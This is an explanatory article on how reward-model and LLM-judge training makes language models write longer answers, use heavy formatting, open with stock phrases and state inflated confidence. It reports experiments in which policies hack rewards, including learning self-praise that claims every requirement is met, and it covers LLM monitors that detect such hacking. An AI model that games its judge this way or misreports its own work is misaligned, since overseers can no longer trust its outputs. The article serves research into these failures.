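Length also grows in training where a program grades mathematics and no judge can have a taste for long answers. Some of that growth is useful, since longer reasoning can solve harder problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that part of it comes from the way GRPO averages its loss. For a group of $G$ answers, GRPO maximises

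$$\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t m_{i,t},\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;c_{i,t}A_i\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old one. The number $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow range around 1. The clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. The important term here is $1/n_i$, which spreads the advantage over the answer's tokens. At the start of an update each token has a weight of $A_i/n_i$.

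If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 400, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.0025. The algorithm therefore discourages the long wrong answer less. When two correct answers each have an advantage of +1, it encourages the shorter one more.

Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's division by length and its division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer as reward rose under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison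 doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that, if the argument is right, training only on correct answers should shorten responses and training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some support for this. With a simpler fine-tuning method, a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct answers.

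The same division also affects training against a model judge, where nearly every group contains some answers that score below average. In the earlier example of four answers, the judge's bonus for length gave the 100-word answer an advantage of −1 and the 400-word answer +1. Dividing by length keeps both signs but makes the push away from the short answer four times as strong per word as the push towards the long one. The judge's scores still determine which answers training reinforces, but the algorithm changes how strongly each score counts.

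Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the longer answers in Singhal's experiments. But it can't explain why balanced data made Stack's answers shorter with the same library.

### Length inertia

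Removing the division doesn't always keep answers short. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. They tested their design choices on a 104-billion-parameter version. Answers kept growing even on easy questions that the model already got right at the first attempt, a pattern they call *length inertia*. When they raised the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average answer nearly doubled in length, but the reward rose only marginally.

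They attribute the growth to a loss that sums over all tokens without dividing by the length of the answer. When they added the division, length stayed flat. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, that removing the division restrained growth.

Dividing by length could explain both results, because it weakens the influence of long answers on training. If most long answers are wrong, it reduces the penalty on them, and length can rise. If most are right, it reduces their reward and limits growth in length. The first case might apply to a small model that rambles when it can't solve a problem, and the second to a much larger model that benefits from longer reasoning. Neither team tested this explanation, and their experiments differ in many other respects.

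Ring-Zero also compared four algorithms with the same reward. Length grew faster under DAPO and CISPO, which strengthen the training signal from improbable tokens, than under GRPO. It grew little under GSPO, which works with whole answers rather than single tokens. Weng and colleagues used GSPO, which may help explain why answers in their study grew by only a tenth.

A third cause, separate from the judge's preferences and the averaging of the loss, was an incomplete reward rule. An early version of Ring-Zero's reward checked that the model had marked off its reasoning but not that it stopped after answering. The policy learned to append endless garbled text, and length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat. Requiring a proper ending solved the problem.

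### Growth without a separate reward model

Answers also grow longer under DPO, which uses no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries of Reddit posts. In the conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer, but DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

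DPO does contain a reward in another form. The formula for the exact solution also works backwards, so any trained policy implies a reward for which it would be the best policy:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Park and colleagues calculated this implicit reward for the answers in the dataset and for answers the trained policy wrote. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits a reward that goes wrong outside its training data, much as a PPO policy exploits a separate reward model.

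The conclusion is plausible, but part of the correlation may be built into the formula. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. When a policy samples its own text, each token is on average more probable under that policy than under the reference model, so the difference between the two log-probabilities tends to grow with the length of the answer. Some correlation with length would therefore appear even if the policy had never learned to favour long answers.

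Park and colleagues also asked whether answers grow simply because the policy moves away from the starting model. They added a term to DPO that discourages length. Some of the resulting policies moved further from the starting model than ordinary DPO policies that wrote equally long answers, and these length-penalized policies also won more often. A policy can therefore move further from the starting model without writing longer answers.

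The training loss may also contribute to longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to answer length. A corrected version of DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and performed better than existing methods. Because DPO handles both the reward and the optimisation in a single loss, it is hard to separate their effects on length.

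### Telling the causes apart in a given run

The surest way to test whether the reward causes longer answers is to change it while keeping the code, prompts and starting model the same. If answers then stop growing or get shorter, the original reward was driving the growth. This happened with Stack's balanced reward model and with the factual-support reward. The drawback is that the test requires a second training run.

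Using the records of an existing run, a developer can correlate the judge's scores with the lengths of the sampled answers for each prompt. A positive correlation means that the scores favour longer answers for that prompt. If the correlation is near zero or negative and answers still grow, the loss or a loophole in the reward is the more likely cause. The check needs repeating as training proceeds, because the judge will be scoring answers unlike those it scored at the beginning.

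If mainly the low-scoring answers grew longer, that would suggest the division by length is the cause. A developer can test this directly by switching the division on or off while keeping the judge the same. Liu and colleagues and Ring-Zero got opposite results from this change, so a developer can't assume which setting will give shorter answers. It also helps to measure the length of the reasoning and the final answer separately, and to read some of the longest outputs to the end, where a failure to stop is obvious.

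These tests can show what made answers longer, but not whether the extra words were useful. To judge usefulness, a developer needs a measure that doesn't come from the training judge, such as a task a program can check or human comparisons of answers of similar length.

In Weng and colleagues' runs, Qwen's answers grew by 11% under the Skywork reward model, 9% under the rubric reward and 12% under the LLM judge. Either all three judges favoured length to about the same degree, or much of the growth came from something the runs had in common, such as the algorithm or the prompts. The Skywork run alone could mislead, because its growth looks like the effect of that model's preference for length.

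## How do formatting, stock phrases and self-praise come to earn reward?

Formatting and stock phrases can earn reward in much the same way as length does. A judge gives them extra credit, and training makes them more common. Experiments that deliberately add a known bias to a judge show each step. Policies trained against ordinary reward models also pick up habits that nobody introduced on purpose.

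### Which formats do judges favour?

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) began by counting how often formatting appeared in preferred and rejected answers from existing comparisons. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap for bold was much wider in AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. There, 43% of preferred answers used bold, compared with 17% of rejected ones.

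Stronger models may use more formatting and also give better answers, so these counts can't show that formatting won the votes. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 200 pairs for each feature by removing it from answers that contained it, and had judges compare the two versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure".

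| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 94 | 71 | 64 | 85 | 48 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 | 60 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 31 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 | 29 |

All six favoured bold but differed on most other features. A policy trained against Skywork-Critic would probably use more emojis, while one trained against FsfairX would probably use fewer. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, though not formatting bias. It has a weaker preference for bold than the original but a stronger one for lists.

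As with length, a win rate above 50% does not always show bias. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a link provides a source. But bold type adds no information, and GPT-4 still chose the bold version in 80% of comparisons and the plain version in 1%, and called the other 19% ties.

Formatting can also reverse a verdict between two different answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers both correctly calculated that a 60-metre building cast a shadow of about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the answer that the researchers considered slightly more rigorous, but switched to the other when they added bold type to it. Zhang and colleagues show two such reversals but don't measure how often they happen.

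### How a few hundred comparisons can bias a reward model

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately introduced a preference for formatting into reward models built on Llama-3-8B. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed the comparisons that contained bold type or lists. They then added a small number of comparisons between two versions of the same answer, marking the version with bold type or a list as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted version higher.

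| Planted comparisons, as a share of the data | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons. The set-up helps explain why so few were enough. The other formatted answers had been removed, so the planted comparisons were the only evidence about bold or lists, and they all showed the same preference. The two answers in each pair were otherwise identical, so nothing else could explain that preference. The same comparisons might have less effect in a dataset with plenty of contrary evidence.

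A reward model learned a strong formatting bias from ordinary data, without any planted examples. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback, the reward model favoured bold in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, more than any of the models trained with planted examples. Yet the imbalance in the labels was modest, since 35% of preferred answers and 28% of rejected ones contained a list in a published version of the dataset.

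These win rates don't measure how much a format adds to the reward. A reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold would score the bold version higher in every pair of otherwise identical answers, but that bonus would almost never be enough to put a bad answer above a good one.

One remedy is to delete every comparison with bold or lists, but this removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. A reward model trained to score formatting separately from quality had almost no preference for bold or lists, and its accuracy stayed close to the original model's.

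### How selection and training amplify the preference

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with planted preferences for bold type and lists to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of formatting. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

That increase is smaller than a dominant format bias would produce. If each answer to a prompt has a probability $p$ of containing bold, at least one of $N$ answers contains it with probability

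$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each answer independently had probability $p=0.43$ of containing bold text, about 99% of sets of eight candidates would include at least one such answer. A reward model that scored answers mainly on bold text would nearly always pick one. Either the model writing the answers rarely used bold for some prompts, or other differences between the answers often mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues saw a much larger change when they trained a different model, which had learned from example answers and rarely used bold beforehand. They used three training methods, all with the reward model that had both planted preferences. The table's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

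| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 |

In offline DPO, the reward model scored one large batch of answers from the starting model, and hardly any of them contained bold text. In iterative DPO, the policy trained in three rounds and wrote new answers for each round. Once the first round had made bold text more common, the next batch contained more bold answers for training to reinforce.

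The KL penalty also restrained iterative DPO less, because each round measured distance from the policy at the start of that round. If every round reached its exact solution with the same reward, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Three rounds would then have the same effect as one round with a penalty a third as strong.

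The iterative DPO model used the most bold and lists, but it also had the best win rate and mathematics score, so some of the lists may have come with better answers. In a separate DPO experiment with Llama-3-8B-it, bold and lists became more common even with the reward model trained without formatted answers, although that reward model had almost no measured preference for lists.

### Planting a bias where its effects are visible

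With an ordinary judge, a developer sees only the total score and can't tell how much of a rise comes from quality. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their planted-bias experiments in CHERRL, a training environment that records quality and bias separately. One LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge looks for one planted feature and returns $b=1$ if it finds it and $b=0$ otherwise. The policy trains on

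$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean score}+\alpha b,\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

The bonus for the planted feature is large enough that an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 earns as much as a perfect answer without the feature.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either instruction following or medical questions. The planted features were particular words, a warm tone, a format with three clearly marked parts, and self-praise, such as a closing statement that the answer meets every requirement. Each feature had its own run on each task. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, the exceptions being tone in instruction following and format in medical answers.

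Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the point when the proxy reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. With a bonus of 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 between the two scores means that a fifth of all answers receive the bonus. The team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Most onsets changed little with the thresholds, but the onset for the three-part format ranged from step 301 to step 443.

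The table also gives each model's score on a benchmark for its training task, either IFBench (instruction following) or HealthBench (medical questions).

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before training | – | – | 31.7 |
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
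| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Before training | – | – | 42.8 |
| Medical | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | "Feel free" closing | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

All six hacking runs ended with lower scores than the run with no planted bias. Self-praise did the most damage on both tasks and left the model worse than before training. The warm tone and the "feel free" closing did less damage. Those models ended slightly above their starting score but missed most of the gain that training without a planted bias had produced.

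This damage barely showed on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a rival's. The instruction-following model that learned self-praise lost 8 points on IFBench but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge happens to favor some of the habits the trained models learned.

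The other results only partly fit this explanation. The medical model that learned self-praise dropped to 8.5 on Arena-Hard, while clean training on the same task gave 10.6. Arena-Hard also tests general requests, and training on a narrow task may change those answers less. Having a different judge or people grade the same answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why some features spread early

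Wang and colleagues call the ease with which a policy finds a rewarded feature its *discoverability*, and measure it by the onset step. They argue that it depends on how often the feature already accompanies good answers. If $a$ is the share of good answers that have the feature and $b$ is the share of poor answers that have it, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

An answer counted as good if its clean score was above 0.5. The data came only from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor answers. If 10% of good answers and 20% of poor answers contain self-praise, the odds ratio is 0.44.

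Training on quality reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers, even without the bonus. For a feature that tends to appear in poor answers, the bonus has to outweigh their lower quality. Consistent with this, the features with higher odds ratios appeared earlier on each task. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both tasks and took more than 450 steps to appear.

The pattern rests on only three features per task, however, and further tests weaken it. Wang and colleagues repeated two runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relation held. But with the smaller bonus, the "feel free" closing appeared much earlier than the three-part format (step 133 against step 316) despite its lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88). The order also contradicted the pattern with the larger bonus. The two features belong to different tasks, which may explain the discrepancy, but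 these runs don't support a general rule.

The feature's initial frequency probably matters too, and the odds ratio doesn't measure that. If 1% of a policy's answers contain a phrase, about 15% of GRPO's groups of 16 answers will include at least one example to reinforce. If only 0.1% contain it, fewer than 2% of groups will.

Wang and colleagues use *exploitability* to mean how quickly a feature spreads once the policy has found it. They connect it to how easily the policy can produce that feature on request. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the requested words 100% of the time, the requested tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the three-part format 66%.

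The three-part format also spread far more slowly than the other features. The share of answers with the "feel free" closing rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, whereas the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Doubling the bonus to 1.0 hardly changed either speed, but it made hacking begin earlier.

This fits the idea that a policy is slow to exploit a feature that is hard for it to produce. But the evidence includes only one such feature, a fixed three-part structure. That format may instead have spread slowly because it conflicted with what many of the prompts asked for, and so lowered the clean score more than adding a word or a closing sentence did.

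### What planted biases leave out

Because the runs on each task differ only in the bonus, CHERRL can show that a particular bonus caused a particular habit. But Wang and colleagues chose the features and set the bonus themselves, so the experiments can't show whether real judges reward the same features, or by how much. The clean score also comes from an LLM judge, which may have its own biases. In a small check, the clean score differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

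A real judge may also reward several features at once, and how much it rewards one may depend on the prompt or on the other features. Nobody has a list of these features in advance, so the developer has to spot them as habits in the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent could detect hacking and find when it began from training records alone, without seeing the clean score or the bonus. The agent compared answers from early and late in training, suggested a possible habit, and searched for the step at which it began. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. A simpler LLM monitor, which read samples from each step separately, missed hacking in three of the six. Every run tested contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

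### Habits that nobody planted

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against two real reward models. One had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies, and the other from people's preferences between short stories. In both cases, the reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. For counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37.

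Some of the learned habits would be hard to predict. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, but a patient will probably notice if most replies start that way.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to stop these habits during training. Every five steps, an LLM read a sample of answers, looked for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for it. Replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty covered them. The final counselling score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. This suggests the habits contributed to the decline. But the penalties targeted many habits together, including excessive length, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

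Correcting the reward model was less successful. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons in which the rejected answer showed one of the known habits, then retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000. When they trained a new policy against it, the reward still rose while the benchmark score eventually fell, and most of the policy's habits were different from the earlier ones. Removing the known biases from a real reward model can leave others for the policy to find, unlike in CHERRL, where taking away the bonus would remove the planted bias completely.

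Self-praise is a concern outside CHERRL too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training models to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts, and warns that the model being trained can raise an LLM judge's score by adding praise for its own prediction. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check that such praise can't influence.

Stock phrases can appear even when training targets honesty. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector, which reads a model's internal activity, to help decide which answers a reward model should learn to prefer. They then trained Llama and Qwen models of many sizes against such reward models and had GPT-4o look for repeated patterns in the answers.

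The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The smallest Llama model tended to end with a question such as "Would you like additional information?" GPT-4o rated the problem as mild in the Llama models, and it generally decreased with model size in both families.

The odds ratio suggests a reason for the Qwen opening. In many of the training scenarios, the truthful answer discloses bad news that a deceptive answer would hide. "Unfortunately" would then appear more often in truthful answers, and a reward model that learned to favour honesty could also favour the word. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this explanation. Reinforcement learning may not be the only source of the phrase, since in one of their examples the model began with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose"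 before that stage of training.

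## Does training against a judge make answers sound too sure?

Model judges often give an answer a lower score when it expresses doubt, so training against them could teach a policy to sound surer than it should. The evidence that judges penalize doubt is stronger than the evidence that policies learn to overstate their confidence. In one experiment, ordinary training against a reward model that penalizes hedging did not change the policy's stated confidence. In another, the policy came to express near certainty about everything, but only when its training prompts included a request to state its confidence.

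### Hedging, stated confidence and calibration

*Hedging* is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "appears to be". *Verbalized confidence* is an explicit statement of certainty in a model's output, such as "Confidence: 8" on a scale of 10. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

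Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets three right, with stated confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong, with 80% and 50%. Its average confidence is 72% but only 60% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

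where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. In the example it is 0.32.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether the model is more confident when it is right. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting half. The example has six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in four, ties in one and has lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A model that gave 60% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

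### How reward models score a hedged answer

Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank four versions of an answer:

$$r(\text{right, direct})\;\ge\; r(\text{right, hedged})\;\ge\; r(\text{wrong, hedged})\;\ge\; r(\text{wrong, direct}).$$

They tested the ranking on the five reward models from their length experiment, using questions on common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. Direct answers began with "The answer is", and hedged answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one, although the ranking places the hedged one higher. Hedging the right answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

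One could reply that directness is a virtue when the answer is known. A doctor who knows the dose shouldn't say "I think". The ranking already allows for this, since it puts the direct right answer first. What the reply can't justify is a preference for directness in wrong answers, and that preference changes what a policy has reason to learn. Let $a$ be the reward that a direct tone adds to a right answer and $b$ the reward that hedging adds to a wrong one. A policy with probability $p$ of being right gains on average

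$$(1-p)\,b-p\,a$$

by hedging. With $a=b$, hedging pays whenever the policy is less than 50% likely to be right. With $b$ three times $a$, it pays below 75%. But if the judge prefers direct wrong answers, $b$ is negative, and hedging loses reward however unsure the policy is.

The preference isn't completely blind to knowledge. Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the most reward. They then checked whether the reward model favoured higher labels on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for DeBERTa. Some reward models evidently hold information about when confidence is deserved, though their scores make limited use of it. (Projecting out the direction that encodes hedging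 brought the scores closer to the ranking.)

### LLM judges don't all dislike hedging

LLM judges have penalised hedging too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had five LLM judges mark answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers, but only 48% when the same answers included expressions of doubt. The larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 95% to 92%. People judged the answers by correctness, regardless of hedging.

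The small judge may have looked worse because some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", could be mistaken for a refusal. Adding phrases of certainty, such as "very confidently", also lowered Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate, to 90%. The judges seem to have accepted plain assertions most often, so training against them would reward a policy more for dropping hedges than for adding claims of certainty.

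In a recent experiment, model judges preferred answers that sounded less sure. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, used fixed rules to hedge 96 answers to questions about images, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the hedged answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average.

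The rewriting also added an opening about "the visual information in the image" and a sentence of filler, so the judges may have preferred the rewritten answers for reasons other than hedging. They may also have been right to prefer them. The judges were looking for claims that the image didn't support, and they flagged such claims in 56% to 64% of the original answers. When so many answers are wrong, hedging is the better choice even under Fein and colleagues' ranking. Whether a judge rewards hedging probably depends on what it is told to look for, as well as on the model.

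### What training does to stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first asked two published pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The versions from before preference training gave a range of scores, while those trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To look for a cause, the researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a test set for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse of two answers had a high confidence number and the better one had a low number, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often. Such lines are rare in reward models' training data, so this preference may be an uncorrected response to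 unfamiliar text.

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows Llama's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the model answered without reasoning first. The last column estimates the model's average confidence by adding its accuracy and calibration error. This works if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, because its calibration error then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

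| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 41% | 0.461 | 0.55 | 87% |
| Ordinary PPO | 47% | 0.425 | 0.54 | 89% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 44% | 0.548 | 0.52 | 99% |
| The same, with a recalibrated reward model | 47% | 0.399 | 0.58 | 87% |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 45% | 0.349 | 0.49 | 79% |

Leng and colleagues tested Llama on six datasets, each with and without reasoning, and ordinary PPO lowered its calibration error in nine of the twelve cases. These results don't support their conclusion that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Much of the improvement came from more accurate answers rather than lower confidence. On grade-school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while the implied confidence stayed at about 99%. Mistral's calibration error mostly changed little.

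PPO did more harm when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score, with calibration error rising in nine of the twelve cases. On science questions answered without reasoning, AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the stated confidence no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the same prompts and algorithm, switching to a recalibrated reward model lowered implied confidence on TruthfulQA from 99% to 87%, which shows that the judge was responsible.

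The two kinds of run differ because training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and ordinary prompts seldom ask for a confidence score. This does not explain how the published PPO and DPO models came to give such high confidence scores.

In a 2026 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. The trained model's stated confidence, AUROC and accuracy on trivia questions all stayed at their starting levels. Training against a judge that favors certainty therefore doesn't always make a model state more confidence. The experiment covered only one model and one judge, and it measured the confidence the model stated when asked, which could stay the same while hedging words disappeared from its ordinary answers.

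A 7-billion-parameter model came to sound less sure after DPO on preferences labelled by an LLM judge, GPT-4V. Liang and colleagues counted hedges in the preference data and in the model's answers before and after training. Among pairs of similar length, the answers GPT-4V preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and on one benchmark the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The counts after training don't correct for length, and longer answers would contain more hedges anyway.

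### Certainty from other parts of training

Researchers also measure confidence by the probability a model gives to its own words, which a reader never sees. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these high-probability wrong answers.

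This effect is large, but it can't be attributed to judges. Post-training combined several methods, including imitation of example answers, and part of the increase came from the chat format. Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate probability on whatever scores well, whether or not the judge gives confident wording higher scores. High probability is also different from confident wording, since a model can write "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.99.

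Scoring by correctness alone can also encourage models to bluff when they don't know the answer, even if a program does the checking and style has no effect on the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

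### Rewarding confidence only when it is deserved

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, which appear in the last two rows of the table. For the recalibrated reward model, they took pairs of good and bad answers and made two versions of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They trained the reward model to prefer the high-score version of the good answer and the low-score version of the bad one. This removed its preference for confident bad answers without noticeably changing how it ranked answers without scores.

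The other correction leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence statement from the answer, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

$$\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5).$$

Stating high confidence raises the reward only when an answer scores above the running average. If that average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.4 with 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% and 0.6 with 20%.

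Both corrections reduced calibration error, and performance on general chat benchmarks stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. The adjusted reward gave the lowest error in the table, but its AUROC of 0.49 is no better than chance. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the policy's confidence overall without making that confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The recalibrated reward model did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.58.

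The formula also gives the policy no reason to report a middling probability. For a given expected score, the reward changes in a straight line with $s$, so the best statement is always 0 or 1. A *proper scoring rule* avoids this. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that is right with probability $p$ and pays a penalty of $(s-c)^2$ expects to lose

$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2,$$

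which is smallest when $s=p$. Honesty then earns the most. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a family of methods that add such a term to a reward for correctness, which on its own leaves stated confidence unsupervised. Training that penalises overconfident errors can work: in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones.

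A scoring rule can be used only when each answer can be marked right or wrong, and no program can do that on most tasks that need a model judge. Leng and colleagues' corrections instead treat a high reward, or a preferred answer, as a sign that the answer is right. If the judge rates a fluent wrong answer highly, training will therefore still push the policy to be confident.

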